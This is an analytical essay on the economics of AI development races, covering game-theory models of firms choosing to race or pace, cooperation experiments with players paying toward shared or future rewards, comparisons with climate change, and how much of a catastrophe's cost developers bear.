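A firm might be able to break the deadlock by committing to slow down. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a different model, in which a company that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course leads its competitors to slow down too. The leader in the example can't make a convincing commitment, because its rival knows it can resume racing at any moment.

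*Racing to Ruin* suggests that commitment matters a good deal. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, every equilibrium ends the race no later than the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology would stay at its present level. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to follow, since by then continuing alone is not worth the danger. Because stops are permanent, neither firm has to fear that the other will resume. But a real company would find it very hard to promise a permanent stop, and permanence also removes the threat to resume racing, which supports cooperation when firms can restart.

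### The threat of renewed racing

When firms can restart, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Both pace until either speeds up, and then both race forever. Between the cutoffs, this rule makes pacing stable. A firm that speeds up has no lead when its rival responds, so it gets only a joint race, which is worth 0.345 in the example instead of 0.400.

A threat like this works only if the firm making it would carry it out, and here it would, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The prospect of a race that both firms want to avoid therefore deters each from starting one. Above the upper cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms do not need the threat there, because each would rather pace even if its rival raced.

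Fudenberg and Koh show that this argument does not depend on their particular formula for profits. It requires that each firm's progress raise its own profits by at least some fixed proportion and never raise its rival's, and that the hazard stay below a ceiling. Under these conditions, permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm does at least as well if both pace as if both race, at every level of capability they will pass through.

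Schelling described a real case of this kind, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything. He thought that each held back partly because the other would probably resume testing if it did. The halt lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing despite this threat and the United States followed within weeks.

Schelling also thought that unwritten limits last only if they are simple and obvious. A halt to all tests is easier to recognise and keep than a halt to tests above a certain size. By that standard, "no faster than safety research allows" is a poor limit, because it is a matter of degree and rivals could honestly disagree about whether one had broken it.

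Some evidence also suggests that people copy their rivals in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players behaved no more safely when it was 90 percent than when it was 60. The other player's last move was the best predictor of their choices. In the main analysis, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move in reply.

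This pattern fits a world with both a racing and a pacing equilibrium, since people who copy each other can settle into either. The support is modest because the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed. The experiment also did not test whether a shared disaster makes rivals hold back, because the setback hit only the player who took the risk.

### Fierce rivalry widens the range where both outcomes are possible

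The distance between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much each firm's progress hurts the other. If β were zero, the cutoffs would coincide and each firm would choose the speed that suited it. The larger β is, the more the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

The paper's example has fairly mild rivalry. Suppose instead that a year at full speed multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 (α = 1), and that a year at full speed by its rival cuts them by about 60 percent (β = 0.95). Firms discount at 10 percent a year, and g is still 0.5. The lower cutoff is then 2.5 percent a year and the upper one is 50 percent.

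These numbers are only illustrative, but they are probably closer to the AI industry, where a better model can quickly take customers from a worse one. Fierce rivalry keeps the lower cutoff low because two firms that advance together mostly cancel out each other's gains, so they lose little by slowing down together. It raises the upper cutoff because a firm that slows down alone loses a great deal. Fierce competition therefore discourages a firm from slowing down first, but it doesn't prove that companies can't cooperate, as some critics claim.

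### Patience and faster safety progress

Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing whenever the hazard rises during a race. A patient firm gives more weight to the later years, when the danger is greatest, so it faces a higher effective hazard. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, patience changes neither the cutoffs nor the effective hazard.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, although it makes a race less dangerous. Racing firms do not get as far ahead of the threshold, so the effective hazard falls or stays the same. But pacing also becomes faster, so firms gain less by racing. In the model, this smaller gain always at least offsets any fall in the hazard.

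The table applies the paper's formulas to its example and changes one number at a time.

| Case | Effective hazard | Cutoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.90 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Discount rate of 2 instead of 3 | 1.12 | 0.5 and 1 | Pacing only |
| Discount rate of 7 | 0.47 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing only |
| Safety speed of 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pacing only |

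If the example's discount rate of 3 stands for 10 percent a year, the other two rates stand for about 7 and 23 percent. Under these assumptions, investors who demand very high returns can push a firm into a race it would otherwise avoid.

When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium if the risk is low enough, even if safety research moves almost as fast as capability can.

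### Models that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see immediately when the other speeds up. Real developers build models in private and may use them for months before release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. Profits, danger and what the rival knows all depend on what the firm has deployed.

A firm that secretly starts racing now has a period of length L before its rival can react. By then it has built a lead of (1 − g) × L, and it keeps that lead for ever, because its rival can only match its speed from then on. If the hazard is a constant h above the threshold, cheating is worth

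(1 − e^(−mL))/m + e^(−mL)/(r − α + β + h), where m = r − α + βg + h

The first term covers the time before the rival notices, and the second covers the race that follows. Firms can sustain pacing only if the sum of these terms is no more than the value of pacing together. With no lag, the sum equals the value of a joint race. It rises with the lag L, so between the cutoffs there is a longest lag at which cooperation is possible. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing works with any lag. Joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version at every lag and every level of danger, because a firm that slows down can't reduce the danger while its rival races level with it or ahead.

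The next table uses the numbers for fierce rivalry. It also shows the largest lead, in months of full-speed development, that a firm on the threshold would give up to bring about joint pacing when everyone can see everything.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing survives | Largest lead a firm would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 5 percent | 7.5 months | 3.7 months |
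| 20 percent | 40 months | 18 months |

A couple of months of secrecy are enough to end pacing when the danger is only just high enough to make it worthwhile, but firms can tolerate a good deal of secrecy when the danger is well above that lower cutoff. The same is true of leads. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, find a similar limit on leads in a model where the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. If the prize for being ahead is large, the two avoid a race only when the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

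A firm can gain by showing its rivals what it is working on. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator work inside the company and track its unreleased models, which would shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn about them. Each firm would then give up the chance to cheat, which would make it a more credible partner.

Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long, the firms can keep racing forever, because a firm that stops gets no quick response. If the delay is short enough, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, under fairly general conditions. But a short delay also gives each firm a reason to wait until it has seen the other stop, so some outcomes in which both stop at once are no longer equilibria.

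The lag model probably understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that firms' top speed never changes, while real developers keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that pause while their computing power grows. As it grows, a secret breakout takes less time, which leaves the other side less time to respond. An agreement that works at the start of a pause may therefore fail later.

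### Disagreement about the danger

Both firms in the model know where the threshold is and how fast the hazard rises above it, but in reality nobody knows either, and estimates vary widely. The worried group of forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 0.3 percent a year, well below the lower cutoff both in the paper's example and under fierce rivalry. Gan's milder scenario, a 25 percent chance over an 18-month race, implies a hazard of about 19 percent a year.

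These figures measure slightly different things. The forecasts average over many years, including some in which AI may not be dangerous yet. They also allow for the possibility that developers slow down, while effective hazard describes an all-out race. Still, the comparison suggests that self-interested firms would start to cooperate only when they believed a very dangerous period had begun or was about to begin.

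The rivals would also have to agree that the hazard is high enough to justify pacing, so cooperation between two firms depends on the beliefs of the less worried one. Suppose one firm in the paper's example thinks the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.4. The second firm values a joint race at 1/2.4, or 0.417, more than the 0.400 it would get from pacing. It will race, and the worried firm does best to race as well.

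A firm may also doubt that its rival will ever stop, whatever the danger. *Racing to Ruin* includes this doubt in a version of its model where the hazard is constant. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two firms that are willing to stop will very probably do so.

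By contrast, an imprecise threshold does not matter much as long as both firms accept it. In the example, even if pacing carried some hazard, both firms would still do better by pacing than by racing as long as that hazard stayed below 0.4. They can therefore cooperate around a threshold that is somewhat too high, though the public would bear the remaining danger.

### More than two firms

Several companies are building frontier AI. In the model, the danger depends on the more capable firm, so by the same logic a single company that kept racing would put all the others at risk, however careful they were. The others would also have to decide whether to punish it by racing themselves, which would hurt everyone who had cooperated.

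In *Racing to Ruin*, the limit on how far firms race holds for any number of them, provided they see every stop immediately. If one of three firms stops at that limit, the other two see it, and each knows that if it stops too, the last firm will have no reason to continue alone. This requires every firm to see every stop and to trust the others to reason the same way, and both become harder as the number of firms grows. In Gan's model, where each developer fixes its research share once and can't respond to the others, adding developers makes each of them race harder.

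### What a disaster costs a firm

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, which makes their conclusion harder to reach. Owners and managers who also cared about their own lives, or anyone else's, would accept less danger, and pacing would be easier to sustain. Real development is also expensive, and the model leaves out the money that slowing down would save.

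The assumption that a disaster ruins both firms matters more. It fits human extinction or a lasting loss of control, but not an accident that bankrupts one developer and leaves its rival with the market. In that case, each firm would have less to fear from the other's speed. A disaster that led governments to shut down the whole industry would also ruin both firms, even if few people died.

Two firms could cooperate faithfully and still expose everyone to a risk that pacing would have avoided. If firms can respond to everything that has happened so far, then for some parameters both prefer taking turns to pacing. One races above the threshold while the other waits, and then they swap. Each profits enough from its own turn to accept the danger. The numbers for fierce rivalry satisfy the conditions for this arrangement as long as the hazard is constant above the threshold and lies between the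 cutoffs.

Another of the paper's results is somewhat reassuring. If safety research moves at more than half of top speed and r exceeds α, Fudenberg and Koh can set an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date that holds in every equilibrium, including the worst. A firm can always pause and rely on its rival's wish to stay in business. Because that option has some value, neither firm will accept an outcome so dangerous that pausing would be better.

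### Who pays for safety progress

In the model, the safety threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do, and neither firm pays for it. The model therefore explains how selfish rivals might accept delay, but not how they would fund the safety research that makes the delay useful.

In the example, suppose that a research programme would raise g from 0.5 to 0.6 while both firms are pacing. The value of pacing would then rise from 0.400 to 0.417 for each firm, or by about 4 percent. If the programme costs 6 percent of one firm's value, the two firms together gain more than it costs, but neither will pay for it alone. Two firms that are both pacing can therefore still free ride on each other's safety research.

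A firm has more reason to pay for the research if it would end a race. In the example, when g is 0.8, racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is worth 0.455. Firms stuck in a race worth 0.345 would gain about a third, so one firm might well fund such a programme by itself. But the programme would have to be large enough to push the industry past the cutoff, and the firm could not be sure of that in advance.

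The threat of renewed racing might also support spending on safety, much as pensions can support a forward good in Rangel's model. Each firm would keep development slow only while the other also paid its share of safety spending. This would be harder to enforce than a limit on speed. Rivals can see a new model once it is released, but they can learn little from a safety budget about how much useful research it funded. A firm would also have to be willing to start a dangerous race because its rival had spent too little.

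## When the harm falls: how far the climate comparison holds

AI safety may protect many of the people who make sacrifices for it, because the danger could come within a few years. People who compare it to climate mitigation assume that both mostly protect people other than those who make the sacrifices. This may be partly wrong even about climate change, because warming already harms the countries that emit greenhouse gases.

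### Paying for a reward that comes later

Researchers have used games with real money to study how willing people are to pay for a shared future. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each student could pay up to €4 a round into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

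A student who pays €20 in a successful group keeps the other €20. A student who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Reaching the target together is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90 percent. Although the students were paying to protect their own money, only five of the ten groups reached the target at that risk, compared with one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent.

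*Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) describes a later version, run with Milinski and others, that changed when the reward came and who received it. Players again had €40 each and a group target of €120. Successful groups earned an extra €45 per player, while players in groups that fell short had a 90 percent chance of losing that bonus. Some groups would get the money the next day and others seven weeks later. For the rest, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would benefit people decades later. The results come from the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013).

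| Reward for success | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid by a group |
|---|---|---|
| €45 each the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| €45 each after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

In the cash versions, a player who pays €20 in a successful group ends up with €65, while one who pays nothing in a failing group ends up with €44.50 on average. In the tree version, the same two players end up with €20 and €40. A selfish player therefore has good reason to help reach the target in the cash versions but none in the tree version.

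Ordinary impatience can't explain much of the difference between the two cash versions. Even at a discount rate of 33 percent a year, the average in the experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite, a seven-week delay reduces the value of €45 by less than €2. With only ten groups in each version, the gap between seven successes and four could also be chance. The failure of all 11 tree groups is much stronger evidence, although two things changed at once, because the reward came decades later and went to other people.

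The tree groups still gave away almost a quarter of their money, and one reached €116. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* that people may give more if reminded how later generations will remember them. On this evidence, people do care about later generations, but less than they care about getting €45 themselves.

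### A resource handed down from group to group

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game in which players gain nothing from their own restraint. Five players, representing one generation, share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation, there is an 80 percent chance that another will follow.

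When players decided individually, 68 percent of them took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools due to pass to a second generation survived the first, and by the fourth generation none was left. In another 20 games, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median, the middle vote of the five. All 20 pools lasted through every generation.

This is mostly because a willing majority is much more likely than a group in which everyone is willing. If 68 percent of people are willing to hold back, a random group of five has about a 15 percent chance that all its members are willing, but an 81 percent chance that at least three are. Voting also makes people more willing, since nobody has to fear that others will take more. With a vote, the share who chose restraint rose to 88 percent, which gives a willing majority about 99 percent of the time.

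The vote has to bind everyone. In another version, it bound only three of the five players, and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five.

Most of these players were already willing to make a sacrifice, and the vote worked by stopping a minority from ruining it rather than by making players selfless. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation more directly by giving some generations only one member. The pool held 60 units and refilled if the generation took no more than 30. A person who decided alone could earn up to €9, the same as each of three people who shared a generation, so restraint cost each person the same amount.

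Of those deciding alone in the first generation, 98 percent left enough for the next. Among those who shared the decision with two others, only 70 percent took their fair share or less. People seem to give up on the future partly because they doubt each other. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) describes similar evidence from a study in which 62 percent of Americans were willing to fight climate change, but participants expected only 51 percent to be.

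Bayle and colleagues recruited their players at public science events in Montpellier, whose attendees probably care more about the environment than most people do, and paid them €2.58 on average. The 98 percent rate of restraint would probably be lower if a month's salary were at stake. The difference between the two versions is more informative than either rate because players were randomly assigned to one or the other.

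### What students can tell us about states

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies of climate cooperation, nearly all experiments. Ninety-two used only students. In 148 the players started with no existing level of cooperation, and in 141 they had not communicated beforehand. Governments, by contrast, already produce large emissions and have negotiated for decades. AI developers are likewise already in a race, with a history of public statements and broken promises.

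Martin and colleagues think that games with a collective target fit treaty negotiations fairly well. Games are a poorer guide to how much people will pay outside the laboratory. Two of the reviewed studies compared people's choices in a game with their donations towards carbon credits, and found that the choices may predict the donations poorly.

A student in these games also decides about their own €40, whereas a minister spends other people's money, answers to voters and companies, and may leave office before the result is known. An experiment with six students therefore cannot establish what the United States or China would do about AI. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful, because they show how behaviour changes when only the reward or the rule changes. They suggest that a personal reward helps a great deal, and that a willing majority needs a way to bind the rest. The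 experiments do not test whether any such rule could bind a state.

### Damage to the country that emits

The tree version of the game assumes that people who pay for climate mitigation get no benefit from it. Most economists have assumed something close to this for countries acting alone, because most of the benefit goes to other countries.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig 2024, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) argues that a large country loses much more from its own emissions than economists had thought. Earlier studies compared a country's output with its own temperature and found that 1°C of permanent warming lowers output by 1 to 3 percent. Bilal and Känzig use global temperature, which better predicts droughts, extreme wind and heavy rain, and estimate a loss of more than 20 percent. Much of the damage also comes quickly, since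 world output is lowest five or six years after an unusual rise in global temperature.

A companion paper, *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025), calculates how much one more ton of carbon dioxide costs a single country or region and compares this with the cost of cutting emissions by 2050.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic cost of a ton, using global temperature | $226 | $216 |
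| Domestic cost of a ton, using local temperature | $22 | $28 |
| Share of the economy worth decarbonising alone, global method | 86 percent | 84 percent |
| Share worth decarbonising alone, local method | 30 percent | 32 percent |

If the higher figures are right, both economies would gain from removing most of their emissions, even counting only the benefits to themselves. Free riding would remain a problem, because the same method puts the worldwide cost of a ton of emissions at $1,367, and the United States bears only about a sixth of that. Smaller countries bear less and may have no reason to act alone.

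The domestic figures also include losses to Americans and Europeans who are not yet born, so they do not show that mitigation pays for itself within one generation. Bilal and Känzig discount at 2 percent a year. By a rough calculation at that rate, if a ton of emissions did the same damage every year, about 59 percent of its discounted cost would fall in the next 45 years, the remaining lifetime of the 40-year-old in the earlier example. For the United States, that share is about $133 a ton, more than the average cost of decarbonisation policies, which is about $80 a ton. With the local-temperature method, it is only $13. Whether climate mitigation mainly benefits future generations therefore depends heavily on a disputed estimate.

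Even by the estimate's own method, the 95 percent confidence interval for the worldwide cost runs from $399 to $2,015 a ton. If the United States still bears a sixth of the cost at the bottom of that range, its loss is about $66 a ton over all future years, and the average policy no longer saves the country more than it costs when the country acts alone.

Critics doubt that any method of this kind can settle the matter. In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) reran several prominent studies and found that reasonable changes in method changed the results a good deal. The effect of temperature varies between places and over time, and no dataset is large enough to capture all of that variation. Curtin and Burgess still accept that emissions do harm and that some cuts are worth making. The EDHEC Climate Institute thinks the global method is a useful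 test of whether local studies miss shocks that hit every country at once, but objects that it hides regional differences.

Another large estimate, from a study in *Nature*, put yearly climate damage in the middle of this century at about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. According to *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised*, a page from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, the study's researchers lowered this to five times after criticism and then retracted the paper in December 2025. The study used a different method from Bilal and Känzig's, so the retraction doesn't refute their work, but it is a good reason not to base a policy on a single new estimate.

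### Fights at home over who pays

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that free riding explains little of the world's failure to act on climate change. If governments held back mainly for fear of free riders, their policies would depend on what other countries do. But they find that governments have often acted without waiting for others. They blame inaction on conflict within countries, between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain. Australia, for example, introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it two years later after a change of government.

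This evidence is weaker than it looks. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish country pollutes whatever the others do, so a policy that ignores other countries is what we would expect from a free rider. Some unilateral action is also consistent with self-interest. On the cost curve Bilal and Känzig use, the United States would decarbonise 23 percent of its economy even if climate change did no damage, because clean technology is already cheaper for those uses.

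The two explanations also reinforce each other. If five sixths of a policy's benefit goes to other countries, its supporters at home have less to fight for and less to compensate the losers with. This doesn't undermine Aklin and Mildenberger's best point, which is that an international agreement may remove the fear of free riders and still fail, because a coal company loses from climate policy whether or not other countries adopt it.

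AI has similar conflicts. A slower pace would cost developers, chip makers and their investors a great deal of money, while everyone would share the benefit. But the owner of an AI company can't expect to escape human extinction, whereas the owner of a coal company in a rich country can expect to escape the worst effects of climate change. If the danger is near, a slowdown would also protect the people who would lose the most money from it.

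### Climate and AI side by side

Hauser lists three features of a dilemma between generations. One group decides while another gains or suffers, the later group cannot reciprocate, and the problem is usually global. AI safety clearly has the last feature. It has the other two only to the extent that the harm falls on later people, and AI safety and climate change differ most in how far this is true.

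| | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between act and harm | About ten years for most of the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide, and centuries for its full effects | Possibly months after a developer builds a system |
| Build-up | Each ton adds a little | A single system could do all the damage |
| Reversibility | Warming lasts for centuries, but people can adapt | None after extinction or a permanent loss of control |
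| Who is alive when harm comes | Many of the payers, and many more people later | Nearly all the payers, if the danger comes soon |
| Threshold | Scientists suspect several tipping points but can't place them exactly | Nobody knows where it is, or agrees on what to measure |
| Visible progress | Anyone can follow emissions and temperature | A safer system and a lucky one can look the same |

The differences in the first four rows give people alive today a stronger selfish reason to pay for AI safety than for climate mitigation. The difference in how harm builds up is especially important. One country's emissions change the climate only a little, so a selfish government can treat its own share as negligible. A developer can't treat its contribution as negligible if its next system might cause the whole catastrophe.

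The factors in the other two rows make cooperation harder for AI. In experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups almost always avoid a dangerous threshold when they know where it is, even if they are unsure how bad crossing it would be. When they are unsure where it is, cooperation collapses.

The payoffs in Jacquet's cash game can illustrate why. Suppose five players have paid €20 each and the sixth is deciding. If the target is exactly €120, withholding €20 means the group misses it, which costs the sixth player 90 percent of €45, or €40.50 on average, so paying is better. Now suppose the target could be anywhere between €60 and €180 with equal probability. Withholding €20 then raises the chance of missing it by only one in six, at an average cost of €6.75, so a selfish player keeps the money.

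In this example, the sixth player would again have a reason to pay, despite the uncertainty, if missing the target cost more than €120. An AI catastrophe could kill the people paying to prevent it, so an uncertain threshold may discourage them less than it did the laboratory players, but only if they believe the danger is real.

A binding vote can also sustain cooperation when the threshold is uncertain. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, reran the game with the refilling pool, with a true threshold of 40 units. They told some players only that it was between 30 and 50. Groups that voted sustained their pools much better than groups that did not, whether or not they knew the exact threshold.

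Progress on AI safety is harder to see than progress on emissions. In Gan's milder scenario, safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. A voter who at first thinks the work is equally likely to be effective or useless, and then sees no catastrophe, should raise the probability that it is effective only from 50 to 53 percent. A politician who funded the work could therefore not expect much gratitude.

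Some people hope that a smaller disaster would persuade companies and governments to act. The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed this year thinks such a disaster is more likely than not by the end of 2050. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* reports an experiment in which some groups risked losses along the way as well as a final catastrophe. Many of these groups suffered early losses, but overall they reached the final target only as often as groups that faced no such risk. A smaller disaster may be more persuasive with AI, since many people still doubt the danger exists, but the experiment gives little support for relying on that.

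### Five years, fifty years or for ever

Current work on AI places the dangerous period in the near future. The cap that Larsen and Dean analyse would start next month, and the dangerous period Gan describes lasts less than six years even under a common rule. Nearly everyone who made sacrifices for safety at the start of the period would still be alive at the end.

The end of the period is much less certain than its beginning. Gan's period ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, but such an AI could be dangerous, and later systems could bring new risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions about harm from AI run to 2050, so they also allow for a danger that lasts for decades.

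Who gains from safety work depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction in each dangerous year, and consider a 40-year-old who would otherwise live to 85. The next table compares a programme that removes the danger for only the first year with one that halves it in every dangerous year. It shows how much each programme raises the person's life expectancy and humanity's chance of surviving the whole dangerous period.

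| How long the danger lasts | No danger in the first year: person | Humanity | Danger halved throughout: person | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9 years | 4 points | 4.6 years | 11 points |
| 50 years | 0.9 years | 0.4 points | 9.4 years | 21 points |
| For ever | 0.9 years | None | 9.4 years | None |

If the danger lasts five years, both programmes are worth a lot to the person who pays and greatly improve the prospects of later generations. Self-interest and concern for later generations are then both reasons to do the same work, although someone without that concern would stop spending on it sooner.

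If the danger lasts fifty years, the one-year programme becomes much less valuable, because the person will probably die in a later catastrophe anyway. The lasting programme becomes more valuable, because it helps for more years. Selfish people who expect a long danger should therefore prefer research that makes AI permanently safer to a temporary reprieve. A reprieve is useful to them mainly if researchers use the time to find a lasting improvement.

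A danger that never ends is no different for the 40-year-old from one that lasts fifty years, since both outlast the person, but the difference matters greatly to later generations. If the risk stays at 5 percent a year forever, humanity can expect to last only about another 19 years, and about 90 percent of the benefit of the one-year programme falls within the 40-year-old's lifetime. Safety work mainly benefits later generations only if the danger ends and leaves them a long future, which is Thorstad's point about existential risk in general.

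If the danger lasts fifty years, many of the people deciding how fast to develop AI in the fortieth year have not yet been born. They could take benefits for themselves and leave part of the danger to their successors, as in Gardiner's account of climate change. The climate comparison is therefore more accurate for a danger that lasts fifty years than for one that lasts five.

These results assume the yearly danger stays the same however long it lasts. If the 23 percent total risk of the five-year case were spread over fifty years, removing the danger for one year would add only about two and a half months to the 40-year-old's life expectancy. A political leader with four years left in office would face a 2 percent chance of catastrophe during that time, compared with about 19 percent if the same total risk were spread over five years. Today's leaders therefore have much less reason to act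 for their own sake if the danger is spread over decades.

### Sending the bill to later generations

If safety work mostly helps later people, perhaps they could pay for it. The philosopher John Broome proposes this for climate change and calls it "efficiency without sacrifice". Suppose a generation plans to leave its successors machines and buildings worth 100, along with emissions that will do damage worth 10. It could instead prevent the damage by spending 4 on cutting emissions, and leave machines and buildings worth 96. It would consume as much as before, and its successors would have 96 rather than 90.

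Broome and the economist Duncan Foley have proposed a World Climate Bank, which would organise government borrowing to compensate people who lose from climate policy. Broome does not think the arrangement is fair, since people who do harm should normally bear the cost of stopping. It is attractive because it would require no sacrifices from people who have refused to make them.

An AI catastrophe might leave nobody to repay the debt, which makes the loan expensive but does not rule it out. If the chance of catastrophe is 14 percent even with the safety work, a lender needs to be promised about 116 for every 100 lent, before ordinary interest. If the chance is 51 percent, as in Gan's more dangerous scenario, the figure is about 204. Survivors could probably afford this, because the economy would be 2.6 times as large after a decade if AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, as Jones supposes.

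The harder problem is that debt cannot move chips or researchers from the future to the present, so somebody alive now has to give them up. In Broome's scheme, they come out of other investment. That is quite practical for safety research, since $10 billion a year is little more than 1 percent of the roughly $800 billion that the largest US cloud companies are investing this year. Taking the money from investment in AI capability would also slow development somewhat.

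A deliberate delay is much harder to finance this way, because some people would die before later generations became rich enough to compensate them, so they would need compensation now. Suppose AI would otherwise have saved everyone who dies during a one-year delay. With a death rate of 0.8 percent and Jones's value of $10 million per life, the average loss is $80,000 per person, nearly a full year of US GDP per person. No government could provide that much extra consumption at once, even if later taxpayers were willing to repay it.

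Most people would not need compensation if the delay made AI safe enough, but many of the old and the seriously ill would. For someone with a 10 percent chance of dying that year, the loss is $1 million at the same value of life, and money would do little for someone who was hoping for a cure.

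## What share of the gains and losses each developer bears

A company can raise money today against profits it expects far in the future, but it cannot charge everyone else for the benefit they get from its safety work. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a company worth $1 trillion and kill 330 million Americans. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the lives are worth $3,300 trillion, so the shareholders bear about 0.03 percent of the loss. Even if that value is ten times too high for a disaster that threatens everyone, they bear only about 0.3 percent.

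Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is still worth $10 billion to these shareholders. Spending about $500 million on safety, or 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, would pay for itself at such a company if it lowered the risk by 0.05 points. But a full point is worth $33 trillion to the American public, so the company will stop paying for safety long before the public would want it to. Slowing down is a separate decision, because the company can also lose its place in the market.

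### Three developers and one prize

Gan quantifies that decision in a model of the race where three developers each choose, once, how much of their compute to spend on capability research. If there is no catastrophe, each ends up with a business of the same value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. A developer with a one-year lead over two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all three. The model includes no danger after AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

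Suppose one of three developers speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. The value of its stake rises by about 0.25 percent because the money comes sooner, and by about 2.5 percent because the developer is more likely to win the prize. When all three spend half their compute on research, the added danger lowers the value of each developer's stake by about 2.75 percent. The developer's own gain and loss cancel out, so it has no reason to slow down, even though its rivals bear two thirds of the damage.

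If all three developers finish a month earlier, nobody's odds of winning change, and each gains 0.25 percent but loses about 8.3 percent. So under a common rule, they would keep slowing down until another month of delay saved them less than the 0.25 percent they gave up by waiting.

That point comes very late. The common rule allows only 0.06 percent of compute for capability research, or about $30 million out of a $50 billion budget, so it is close to a pause. The dangerous period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 6 percent. If the rule may delay the finish by no more than a year, the lowest achievable chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

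Waiting costs the owners little. By Gan's formulas, each company is worth more than three times as much under the common rule as in the race when profits are discounted at 3 percent a year, and about two and a half times as much at 10 percent. In the milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule raises each company's value by about a fifth at 3 percent and by almost nothing at 10 percent, so impatient investors would want a faster rule.

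An investor with equal stakes in all three companies would have no reason to want a race, since one of them wins the prize either way. A manager paid in one company's shares would also prefer the rule to a race, but would gain by breaking it if the others followed it.

### The prize and the shared danger

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality both push the developers to move faster than would suit them jointly. Gan removes each in turn to measure its contribution. The table gives the results for the more dangerous scenario, with the 37 months calculated from the paper's formula.

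| | Compute for capability research | Dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds for the three | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger it adds will accept three times as much danger for the same private gain, including the gain from a better chance at the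 prize.

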